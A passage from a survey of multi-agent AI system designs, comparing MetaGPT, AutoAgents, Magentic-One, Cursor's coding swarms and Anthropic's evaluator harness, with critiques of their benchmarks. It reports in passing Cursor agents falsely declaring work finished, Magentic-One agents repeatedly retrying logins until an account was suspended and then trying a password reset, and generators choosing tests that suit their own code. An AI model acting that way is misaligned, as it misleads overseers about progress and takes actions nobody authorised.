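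A fixed order works less well when a task differs from the ones its designers had in mind. In the 2023 design, even a request to fix one line of an existing program would begin with a requirements document and an analysis of competing products. If a task needs a skill that no role has, the system cannot add an agent that has it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that MetaGPT could not fully handle user interfaces because it lacked suitable agents and tools.

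Users could not easily make up for this rigidity by stepping in. Hong and colleagues list interrupting a working agent, or choosing its starting point, as a key challenge. They also note that a real company's procedure may change as people work together. The survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) contrasts MetaGPT's protocols, which suit one kind of task, with the more general challenge of keeping agents coherent over long periods without such protocols, as in Smallville. Smallville is more flexible by this comparison, but its agents never had to deliver a working product.

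The fixed order seems a reasonable tradeoff for routine software, since most such projects need requirements, a design and code. The missing route back to the Architect is a separate weakness, because a system can keep its roles in a fixed order and still revise an earlier document when a test fails.

### How the design has changed

The 2023 paper includes an early attempt to let the team learn. Before a new project, each agent reviews feedback from previous projects and revises the constraints in its own instructions. These revisions do not change the format of the documents, and they cannot help a project already under way.

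MetaGPT's developers soon made the sequence less rigid. According to notes in the source code from late 2023, they added support for building on earlier work incrementally. They also added a branch that sends work either back to code writing or on to the QA Engineer, depending on a summary of the code. This gives the system another chance to repair code, but still does not involve the Architect.

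A larger change appears in documentation drafted for MetaGPT about RoleZero, a general template for agents. The documentation lists several of the same problems with SOPs. They suit one setting and adapt poorly to others, and each new need requires custom development. For example, agents built to expect one folder layout cannot work on an outside project that uses a different one. An interrupted process also has to restart from the beginning.

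A RoleZero agent can break a goal into subtasks, adjust its plan, retry a task with new constraints after an error, or ask a person for help. It is also meant to resume from the last successful step after an interruption. The original sequence lacked these re-planning and recovery abilities. The text describes them as design goals and capabilities and reports no tests of how well they work.

The same documentation describes an environment in which a Team Leader agent coordinates messages among the other agents. Users can also write directly to a particular agent. This design is much closer to an orchestrator with workers than the original system, which distributed messages by subscription alone. A fixed SOP remains available as a setting, at least for the Product Manager.

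DeepWisdom launched MGX, a commercial product with a similar team, in February 2025. *What is MGX* lists a Team Leader, a Product Manager, an Architect, an Engineer and a Data Analyst, with no separate Project Manager or QA Engineer. The product is now called Atoms, and its launch text on Product Hunt keeps MetaGPT's original idea, describing the team as based on real software SOPs. VentureBeat's *MetaGPT's coordinated AI teams promise to accelerate software development* likewise describes agents with predefined responsibilities passing work along a structured pipeline.

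## AutoAgents, which designs a new team for each task

AutoAgents defines its roles after reading the request, whereas MetaGPT uses the same five roles for a snake game and a customer database. When asked for a novel about the awakening of an artificial intelligence, AutoAgents created a story planner, a researcher, a character developer and a writer, and listed the steps for them to follow.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *AutoAgents* that writing expert agents by hand takes a lot of work and limits where a system can be used. They presented AutoAgents at the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Four of its agents are the same for every task: a Planner and three monitors, which the paper calls observers. The Planner, the Agent Observer and the Plan Observer design the team in a drafting stage. The Action Observer then directs that team in an execution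 stage.

### Drafting the team and the plan

The Planner first writes a list of agents. Each agent has four parts, A = {P, D, T, S}:

- The prompt P sets out the agent's expertise, its goal and the constraints it must respect.
- The description D adds detail that the Planner and observers use when they write and inspect the plan.
- The toolset T lists the tools the agent may use, chosen from a set that the developers fixed in advance.
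- The suggestions S advise the agent on how to do the job, for example what its output should look like.

Each agent gets only some of the tools, because Chen and colleagues expected too many options to confuse it. In the experiments, every agent ran on GPT-4, so a "Film Historian" and a "Sports Historian" differed only in their instructions and tools. The paper lists this as a limitation.

The Planner also writes a numbered plan. Each step lists the agents responsible, the input they need and the output they should produce. The last step always goes to a Language Expert, which has no tools and answers the user's original question from the earlier results.

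The two drafting observers then criticise this work. The Agent Observer looks for agents with missing parts, agents that do not suit the task, and roles that are redundant or absent. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps are enough to finish the task. The Planner revises the team after the first review and the plan after the second. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if the observers have no more suggestions. The observers are instructed to try not to repeat earlier suggestions, so an objection that the Planner ignores in the first round may never come up again.

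In one example from the paper, the task was to build the game Tetris. The Planner alone created only programmers, but with the observers' feedback it added experts in game design, interface design and testing.

### Carrying out the plan

The Action Observer works through the steps in order. For each step, it collects the relevant earlier results and passes them to the agents named in the plan. An agent working alone chooses an action, carries it out, records the result and continues from there, up to five times. Agents sharing a step take turns in a fixed order for up to five rounds, each building on what the others have written.

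AutoAgents has three kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the work on the current step and starts empty at each step. Long-term memory keeps the results of every finished step. Dynamic memory holds what the Action Observer selects from long-term memory for a given step, so that an agent does not have to read the whole history.

In one example, the user wants a story set in the world of *How to Train Your Dragon* that includes the answers to five trivia questions. Four historians, specialising in sport, mountaineering, film and exploration, find the answers. The Action Observer then gives all five answers to a Story Weaver, which writes the story. The printed plan ends there, without the Language Expert that the instructions require. Either the Plan Observer did not correct the omission or the figure leaves out the last step.

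### What the Action Observer can change

The paper describes the Action Observer as a manager that assigns tasks, verifies each agent's results and adapts the plan as work proceeds. In Chen and colleagues' published algorithm, only one line covers adapting the plan, in which the Action Observer "coordinates" the steps and "monitors execution" after each step. The algorithm never returns to the drafting stage, and the Planner has no role once execution begins.

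The Action Observer's prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, is more specific. It instructs the agent to read the request, the completed steps and the unfinished steps, then choose the next step. If that step is not in the plan, the agent can add it and assign it to "a verification role from the existing expert roles". The agent can therefore reorder the work or insert a check, but the prompt does not instruct it to create an agent or give an existing one a new tool.

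The Action Observer's prompt also has no instruction to check whether the previous result was correct. It does have an instruction to pass on earlier information unchanged, so a wrong figure reaches the next agent. A worker can end its own step by choosing an action called "Final Output", although according to the main text, refinement continues until the Action Observer finds agreement.

Suppose AutoAgents is writing the report on three companies' revenue, and one company's annual report turns out to be a scanned image. The Planner gave the team a search tool and a calculator, but no tool for reading images. A worker can report the problem, and the Action Observer can ask another agent to try, but no agent can read the file. The Planner could add an agent with the right tool, but the design has no way to ask it to, so the system has to finish without the figure or make one up.

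Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work that the first plan may not be good enough, and that later systems will need to detect errors quickly and adjust their plans.

AutoAgents is very flexible before the run but much less flexible during it. The Planner decides the team and the steps, and the observers check both only by reading them. Workers can gather outside evidence through their tools. The run ends when the last step is done, and the system returns that step's output without separately checking it against the request. In an example story about the Lion King, the Language Expert's job was to review grammar, coherence and interest. It approved the story twice without changes, and no step in the plan checked the story's trivia answers.

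### How much the observers added

The first published test used 80 open-ended questions. Three volunteers, who did not know which system had written which answer, preferred AutoAgents to GPT-4 alone on 62.5% of them. They preferred it to AgentVerse, another system that generates teams, on 77.5%. A language-model judge gave AutoAgents higher win rates, 76.3% against GPT-4 and 91.3% against AgentVerse.

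The criteria rewarded detailed, comprehensive answers, which probably helped AutoAgents. In the paper's vaccination example, AutoAgents' answer is longer than GPT-4's. The comparison with AgentVerse also used a configuration written for brainstorming, which may not have suited every question.

The second test was to write a short story on a given topic that included the answers to either five or ten trivia questions. There were 100 stories of each kind. The score was the percentage of questions whose answers appeared in the story.

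| Method | Five questions per story | Ten questions per story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.9 |

In Solo Performance Prompting, one model invents several experts and plays all of them. This method gained 5.3 points with five questions and 7.7 with ten, compared with 7.4 and 8.9 for AutoAgents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from prompting the model to consider several kinds of expertise, rather than from running the experts as separate agents. An earlier version of the AutoAgents paper reports a score of 85.3 instead of 85.9 with ten questions, which makes AutoAgents' lead there even smaller.

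An ablation then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of AutoAgents | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 90 |
| Without dynamic memory | 89 |
| Without collaborative refinement | 88 |
| Without self-refinement | 87 |
| Without the drafting observers | 87 |

AutoAgents scored three points lower without the observers, a difference that could easily be chance. The test used only the last 20 stories, with five questions each, so three points is three answers out of 100. A score near 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the loss as marked and as evidence that discussion during drafting is essential.

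The ablation's baseline is also wrong. GPT-4 with a plain prompt is listed at 74.6, the same score it has on the full set of 100 stories, but a single count of 100 questions can only produce a whole number. The 84.4 listed for Solo Performance Prompting has the same problem. The paper's claim that the complete system improved on the baseline by 20.6% therefore seems to compare scores from different sets of stories.

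The observers may still be useful despite these results. Trivia stories need little planning, and the Tetris example suggests that criticism may matter more when a task requires several kinds of work. Every version included the Action Observer, so its contribution is unmeasured.

### Redundant roles and failed recruitment

A system that creates its own roles can create more than the task needs. In another of the AutoAgents examples, a Zootopia Expert and a Historical Expert share the step of fitting trivia answers into a story. The Historical Expert returns the other agent's story almost word for word, so the extra round of computation changes almost nothing.

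*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured this kind of duplication in eighteen trials and found it in every one. Duplication was among the worst when the system had three workers for a task that suited two, because the agent allocating the work invented overlapping subtasks for the third worker instead of leaving it idle. Duplication also increased when the workers could read the user's whole request, perhaps because each could then treat more of the job as its own.

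*AgentInit* (2025) tries to prevent redundancy by choosing a varied team from the generated candidates. It converts the agents into embeddings and measures the similarity of the closest pair. Its selection method reduced this similarity by a modest 3.5% on average, and two agents with quite different descriptions could still do the same work.

Team generation can also fail before any work begins. AgentVerse, another 2023 system, starts with a recruiting step in which a model must list a set number of agents in a specific format. The software cannot read a list that does not match this format.

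In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of error stops AgentVerse. They rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one codebase and checked each against its original. When AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, format errors caused 57.4% of its failures on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 52.9% of those on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In those cases the system produced no final answer. The reported share on a set of difficult science questions was 22.3%, but the percentages for that set add up to 102%, so at least one is wrong.

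Larger models in the same family did not show this sharp drop on MMLU-Pro, so the problem is probably much rarer with the leading models of late 2026. It still matters to builders who use small models to save money.

Formatting can also distort the scoring. With a larger model, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but only 25.6% under a rule that matched text. Published comparisons between generated and fixed teams may therefore depend partly on how the researchers extracted the answers.

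Other systems generate the team as a computer program, which can fail in more ways. MAS-GPT, for example, is a language model trained to write such programs. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems MAS-GPT generated ran successfully on 71.5% of a set of reasoning tasks, but on only 1.2% of a set of software repairs. The paper's own method describes a team in a structured configuration file, which lists the agents, their models and tools, and who passes results to whom. Ordinary software then runs the team from that file, and these runs succeeded at least 96% of the time on every benchmark.

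### Do generated teams beat fixed ones?

In later tests, teams designed from the request alone rarely beat good fixed teams by much, and sometimes did far worse. Huang and colleagues compared twelve methods on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming. The table shows the average accuracy of five of these methods with two open models.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
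|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| One model, most common of several answers | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Fixed team that debates the answer | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| AgentVerse | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| MAS-GPT | 63.6 | 63.4 |

MAS-GPT ranked first with Llama, but with Qwen it fell slightly behind both the fixed debate and a single model answering several times. Ye, who helped lead this comparison, had also led the work on MAS-GPT. These benchmarks mostly require a single answer, so there is little work to divide among specialists.

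Hu and colleagues retested AutoAgents on more demanding tasks. BBEH contains hard reasoning problems, WorkBench contains office tasks such as scheduling and email, and SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing real open-source programs. All scores below are percentages and were obtained using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| System | BBEH | WorkBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 33.2 | 40.1 | 33.6 |
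| Peer Review (fixed team) | 38.4 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| MetaGPT (fixed team) | not tested | not tested | 40.9 |
| ChatDev (fixed team) | not tested | not tested | 26.1 |
| AutoAgents | 23.8 | 40.4 | 8.7 |
| EvoMAS | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.7 |

AutoAgents matched the single agent and beat the fixed team on office work. On software repair, it did far worse than MetaGPT, whose roles suit that task. Tools may explain part of that gap, because the single agent ran in a harness built for editing code repositories. The designers of a competing system made the comparison.

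EvoMAS generates teams too, but it tests them before choosing one. For each task, it takes a few team configurations from a pool and runs them. A language model judges the results, and another reads the traces, finds the main weakness and changes one part of a team, such as an agent's instructions. It can also combine two teams. After several trials, the system keeps the best team and adds it to the pool for later tasks. Unlike AutoAgents, EvoMAS can therefore change a team after a failed attempt.

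EvoMAS used 29 million tokens on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 2.3 million for the single agent, but the extra tokens alone do not explain its lead. The single agent's score stayed at 33.6% when it was allowed to continue until it had used 29 million tokens. Choosing the best of ten attempts, which took 40 million tokens, raised it to only 37.8%.

EvoMAS also depends on starting with good designs. On a small version of BBEH, it scored 47.6% with its usual pool of human designs and 33.5% with an empty pool after the same number of steps. Agents could supply many of these designs, since pools written by agents scored within 1.7 points of the human ones. Repeated trials would be harder to use outside a test environment, because a team that sends the wrong email cannot take it back.

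*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable to automatically generated teams. It compared them with a single model that answers several times and keeps the most common answer. The teams consistently did worse and cost up to ten times as much. On one dataset, teams designed by experts were more accurate and cheaper than the generated ones. Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the generated designs and found "architectural bloat", meaning complexity that served no useful purpose.

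Generated teams looked better in a test of scientific data analysis. *ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five team-generating methods on 100 tasks from published Earth science studies, such as forecasting river flow. Each method ran in two versions, all on GPT-5. A single agent scored 11.0 out of 100. Nine of the ten versions beat that score, and the best reached 32.0, but those nine took between 1.85 and 4.5 times as long as the single agent.

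The teams' advantage came mainly from producing usable numbers more often. Their usable numbers met about the same share of the scientific targets as the single agent's. The single agent had only one turn, so some of this advantage might disappear if it could detect a crash and try again. The benchmark also included no fixed teams. One version of AutoAgents scored 8.2, the only score below the single agent's, but the researchers had limited it to five test queries per category, which left most of the test unanswered.

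Some methods in this test search for one team design per kind of task and reuse it, while AutoAgents makes a new team for every request. *OOPMAS* (2026) defines the second approach as finding the set of agents and the workflow that together score highest for each request. A new team can fit an unusual request more closely, but builders can test a reusable design before using it.

### Adding agents after work has begun

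Several newer systems address the weakness in AutoAgents more directly by letting the team change during the run. AgentVerse could already adjust its team between rounds of work.

In *AOrchestra* (2026), an orchestrator creates each worker when it delegates a piece of work, and specifies the worker's instruction, background information, tools and model. If an annual report turned out to be a scanned image, the orchestrator could create a worker with an image-reading tool for the next step, without having planned for one at the start.

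The orchestrator may not detect a problem until a worker has used up its allotted steps. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) therefore lets a worker pause and ask for help, for example when the task is ambiguous or an essential tool is missing. The orchestrator can then change the worker's information, tools or budget, or stop it altogether. This still relies on the worker detecting that it is stuck, so it doesn't help when a worker misreads a figure and doesn't notice the mistake.

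In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a supervisor diagnoses what the team lacks. When the task was to make low-level programs run faster, the supervisor created a debugger that could work only on a separate test file, so it could not damage the main program. It also created a "Fresh-Eyes Agent" to retry approaches the team had dismissed. Roles like these would be hard to plan at the start because the need for them depends on how the work goes.

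*EvoMAS* (2026) provides the best numerical evidence for changing course during a run. Its system, unrelated to the EvoMAS that tests several teams, chooses from a pool of ready-made agents as the task develops, and can gather more information, refine an answer or stop early. It averaged 65.0% on four benchmarks of research and question answering, compared with 34.8% for the best method that fixed its workflow in advance. With a pool of four agents instead of seven, its average was 45.0%, still above the fixed workflows, so much of its lead depended on which agents were available.

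## Hierarchies in which planners direct workers

In a hierarchy, a planner hands out the steps and receives the results, so it is well placed to change the plan partway through a task. In the two main forms of hierarchy, either a single orchestrator both plans the work and judges its progress, or a separate agent judges progress.

### Magentic-One, where one agent plans and monitors

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research system for general tasks involving websites and files. A typical test question is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The system has to look up the birthplaces, find their coordinates and compare them.

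An agent called the Orchestrator directs four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer opens documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them without a language model. Fourney and colleagues divided the work by tool, while MetaGPT divides it by job title. They reasoned that a researcher and a data analyst might both need a browser, whereas a single browser agent can serve any task. The Orchestrator operates web pages only through WebSurfer, sending it an instruction and getting back a screenshot and a description. The paper compares this to technical support by telephone.

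The Orchestrator works in two loops, each with its own written record, or ledger. The outer loop keeps the task ledger. Before planning, the Orchestrator fills in four lists: facts given in the request or already verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Listing guesses separately lets the system use what the model remembers from training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its workers and writes a plan that assigns each step to one of them. The plan is a guide that agents don't have to follow exactly.

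The inner loop keeps the progress ledger. At every turn, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Work continues while the counter is at two or below, which gives the workers a chance to get past small problems such as a page that fails to load. When the counter goes above two, the Orchestrator leaves the inner loop. It writes down what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently, then updates the task ledger and revises the plan. All the agents clear their contexts and start again from the new plan.

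For the revenue report, WebSurfer might search for the second company's annual report, try the company's website and search again without success. After the third failure, the Orchestrator can record that the annual report is not out yet and plan to add up four quarterly statements instead. Neither AutoAgents nor the 2023 version of MetaGPT has a comparable rule for deciding that a plan has failed.

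The counter detects stalled work, so it misses errors that don't slow the work down. If a worker copies a figure in euros as if it were in dollars, the Orchestrator receives a number, which looks like progress. The number may then enter the task ledger as a verified fact and survive the next reset, because the ledger carries over to the new plan.

The run ends when the Orchestrator judges the request satisfied or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then reviews the full record and gives an answer or its best guess. No other agent checks this decision. In the designers' own analysis of the logs, finishing without enough checking was the second most common problem, after repeating unproductive actions.

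Repeated attempts can also do damage. During development, a setup error stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. Clearing the agents' contexts cannot undo actions like these. Fourney and colleagues recommend that systems pause and ask a person before taking costly or irreversible steps.

### What the ledgers contributed

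Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools. It answered 32.3% of the 300 test questions correctly when its agents ran on GPT-4o, and 38.0% when Coder and the Orchestrator's outer loop used o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4 alone had scored 6.7% and people 92%.

The ablation used the GPT-4o version and a separate set of 165 GAIA questions. Replacing the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next lowered performance by 31%. Removing workers lowered it by 21% (Coder and ComputerTerminal) to 39% (FileSurfer). These are presumably relative falls, since the full system answered only about a third of the test questions correctly.

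The simple orchestrator lacked not only ledgers but also a plan, progress questions, loop detection and a way to give workers explicit instructions, so the 31% measures the combined effect of all of these. It doesn't show how much the stall counter or re-planning contributed, which would require testing a version that kept its first plan to the end. Fourney and colleagues also didn't test a single agent with the same tools, and they list comparing single agents with teams as a key question for future research.

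In the ablation logs, the Orchestrator could work around a missing worker. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, the team had FileSurfer read a program and predict its output. Without FileSurfer, it looked for an online PDF viewer. The Orchestrator can change the steps but not the team, which always has the same five members. Fourney and colleagues note that agents a task doesn't need can distract the Orchestrator, and that it cannot bring in expertise the team lacks.

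The design also has high fixed overhead. Most problems took dozens of model calls, and a task could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. Magentic-One compared better with rival systems on hard tasks than on easy ones. The paper suggests that the system's extra machinery helps with long tasks but adds chances for error in short ones.

### Why Cursor's equal agents stalled

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, adopted a hierarchy after trying to do without one. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the company tried to run hundreds of agents on one project for weeks. The best-known project was a web browser written from scratch.

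A follow-up, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the history in more detail. A single agent wrote a plan for the browser but lost track of it, and often stopped and claimed success when it was far from finished. Cursor then had an agent divide the project into tasks that could run in parallel, and people started an agent for each. This was faster, but the results were not much better because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

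The next design gave all the agents equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. The file had a lock that only one agent could hold at a time, to prevent two agents from taking the same task. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

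Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. Agents then spent less time waiting, but they still chose small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other work, and none took on the large, difficult parts of the browser. They could work for long periods without bringing the project closer to completion.

Sharing a codebase doesn't always have this result. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), 16 agents worked on the same code without active human intervention and produced a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. The two projects differed in size, task and model, so we can't tell which of these explains their different results.

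### Planners that start other planners

Cursor's first hierarchy had a planner that wrote the whole plan in advance, an executor that gave tasks to workers, and a judge. According to Lin, the slowest worker held up everyone else, and when agents discovered a new problem, the plan could not change until the next cycle.

Cursor then merged the planner into the executor. The executor could change the plan at any time, but it also had to explore the code, hand out tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the project was finished. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and declare the project complete too early. Lin attributes these problems to the executor having too many jobs at once. Magentic-One's Orchestrator also combines planning with monitoring, but its tasks last minutes instead of days and it leaves all the hands-on work to other agents.

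In the design Cursor settled on, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes tasks but no code. When part of the project is large enough to need its own plan, the planner starts a sub-planner for it, and that sub-planner can start others. In a project to build a browser, for example, a sub-planner might be responsible for page layout and start another just for tables. Workers take tasks from the planners and complete them, each in its own copy of the code.

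Workers have no information about the wider project and do not communicate with each other. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) attributes this design to the limited context window. An agent that does everything has to keep the overall goal, its current position and the details of the code in context together. With the roles separated, a worker can use its whole context for one narrow task, and a planner's context never fills up with code. Lin suspects that this division of context matters more than running agents in parallel.

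A worker with so little information cannot determine whether its task duplicates another or no longer matters. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff to the planner that requested the task, describing what it did, where it departed from the instructions, and any concerns. The planner receives this handoff even if it had considered its part of the project finished, and can respond by creating new tasks. Each planner can therefore re-plan its own part at any time without waiting for the others.

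### The judge and the integrator

The judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the system should continue. If it should, the next cycle starts with new agents that have not seen the earlier conversations. Lin says this is meant to counter drift and tunnel vision. An agent that has worked for days may keep pursuing an approach that no longer makes sense, while a new agent starts from the current code. The restart clears mistaken assumptions from the agents' contexts, but any already built into the code remain.

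Lin's two accounts differ on how long Cursor kept the judge. The January report includes it in the design with planners and sub-planners. According to the follow-up, the judge was part of the first hierarchy, and Cursor removed it because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor that declared the project finished too early came directly after this change, which suggests that the judge had been useful.

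Cursor also dropped the integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the workers' changes and resolved conflicts between them. It became a bottleneck because changes from hundreds of workers had to pass through it. Cursor concluded that workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

Cursor relaxed its standards for individual changes too. When every change had to be error-free, a single typo could hold up the whole system, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same fault and get in each other's way. The final design accepts a small, steady number of errors, assuming other agents will soon fix them. Lin suggests adding a final clean-up before release. Tolerating errors seems reasonable when they stop the program from running, because later agents will encounter them. A feature that runs but does the wrong thing could go unnoticed for much longer.

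### What Cursor's first runs produced

The browser run lasted close to a week and produced more than a million lines of code. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Jonas Nelle, an engineer at the company, told Goldman he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that it was better than anything earlier models could have made. Lin notes that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected the code to have faults.

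Some of the faults came from the instructions. Agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent time on features that few sites use. They also used existing code libraries, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. The first simple version had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin describes as a failure of the original specification. Planners and workers couldn't correct these problems, because all their tasks followed from the same instructions.

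In a later run, the rules about libraries were clearer and the code was reorganised into many separate packages. This left the project badly broken, but within a few days the agents were getting it working again. This is the best example of recovery in Lin's accounts of these early runs, though people had rewritten the instructions first.

Cursor also used the system on its own software. One run took more than three weeks to move the company's code from one interface framework to another, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new code passed the automated tests but still needed careful human review. In another project, a long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code for release.

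### What the later swarm changed

By July 2026, Cursor had rebuilt the system, which it calls a swarm. Lin describes several problems that appeared when hundreds of agents changed the same code, and how Cursor dealt with them.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Two planners build the same thing in different ways | Planners settle design questions before delegating, so that no two sub-planners decide the same one |
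| Planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles contradictions |
| Workers handle conflicting changes badly | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Some files grow until everyone's changes collide there | Workers flag the file, the system blocks new changes to it, and another agent splits it up |
| Agents avoid changing core code even when it needs it | Agents may break core code if they leave a comment explaining why |

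The neutral agent brings back part of the integrator's job. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but the July report finds that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. The neutral agent handles only conflicting changes, so other changes don't have to wait for it.

Allowing agents to break core code helps them redo work that depended on an error. When an agent changes a core function, every part of the program that still relies on the old version fails to compile. Agents that encounter these failures find the comment and update their own parts. MetaGPT's repair loop had no equivalent mechanism, but this one also has limits. If a function starts returning amounts in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the program may still compile and the error will remain.

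Cursor also tried several kinds of reviewers, giving some a worker's full record, some only its output, and others only the codebase. No single kind caught every problem, but combining reviewers with different information and different models caught more. Lin suspects that this combination contributed a lot to the quality of the results but reports no ablation.

To test the new swarm, Cursor asked it to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, the tests or the internet. Cursor then measured how many queries the new database answered correctly, using a test suite the agents had not been told about. Cursor gave the old swarm the same task, models and time limit.

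After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new swarm later reached 100%. The two swarms worked most differently with Grok 4.5.

| Measure, with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
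| Code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Length of the test | Cursor paused it before two hours | Four hours, reaching 80% |

The old swarm saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, so high activity did not indicate progress.

### Cheaper models as workers

In two of the four versions, a leading model planned the work and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model made by Cursor, carried it out. The cost figures come from Lin and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

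| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price largely determined the total cost. The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, while those under Opus 4.8 cost $411. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large project, such as how to divide the work, need the strongest model. Once the planner has written detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

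The choice of planner also affected how much the workers cost. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 used far fewer tokens, though each one cost about twice as much. But its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, which made the whole run more expensive.

These results come from a favourable test. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of outside notes, points out that Cursor was testing its own system and its own worker model on a single task with an unusually good test suite. The manual also gave the planners a far more complete description of the goal than most projects have. The design can also depend on the model. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust its prompts.

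### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's system for building software has only three agents and puts much more of its effort into checking. *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) compared this system with a single agent on the task of building a program for making retro video games. The planner turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, to be built in ten sprints.

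Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on a contract. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. Agreeing on tests before coding makes it harder for the generator to choose tests that suit code it has already written, which MetaGPT's repair loop allows.

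After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the program and tested its server and database. It graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed report. A summary of the article, also titled *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, describes two bugs the evaluator found. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the start and end of the user's drag, and a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a number.

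Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the article, set the evaluator's standards by hand. For an earlier web design experiment, he wrote four grading criteria and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. For software, he spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs, looking for cases where its judgement differed from his, and changing its instructions. The evaluator's standard is therefore close to one person's judgement, and another builder might have to repeat the process.

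The criteria influenced the generator as well as the grades. In the web design experiment, the phrase "museum quality" pushed designs towards a similar look. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, but Rajasekaran often preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

The evaluator also missed problems in the finished game maker, including small layout faults, awkward controls and bugs in less accessible features. When Rajasekaran played a level, his character overlapped a platform and he couldn't get past a wall too high to jump. The three-agent system took six hours and cost $200, compared with 20 minutes and $9 for the single agent.

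### What newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic sees each part of such a system as resting on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and several of these assumptions soon stopped being true. An earlier version of the system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context filled, so Anthropic regularly replaced the agent with a new one that received written notes from the last. Opus 4.5 mostly did not have this problem, so the three-agent system ran without these resets.

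Opus 4.6 could also build for more than two hours without sprints, so Anthropic removed them and had the evaluator check the program only near the end. Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the generator started building right away and produced a program with fewer features.

Rajasekaran first tried removing many parts of the system at once. The results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. This is an informal ablation, without the repeated runs or scores needed to measure the size of each effect.

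The simplified system then built a music production program in about four hours, for $124. In its first review, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on without recording anything. Both features were central to the program, so checking was still worthwhile on a task this hard. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude cannot hear.

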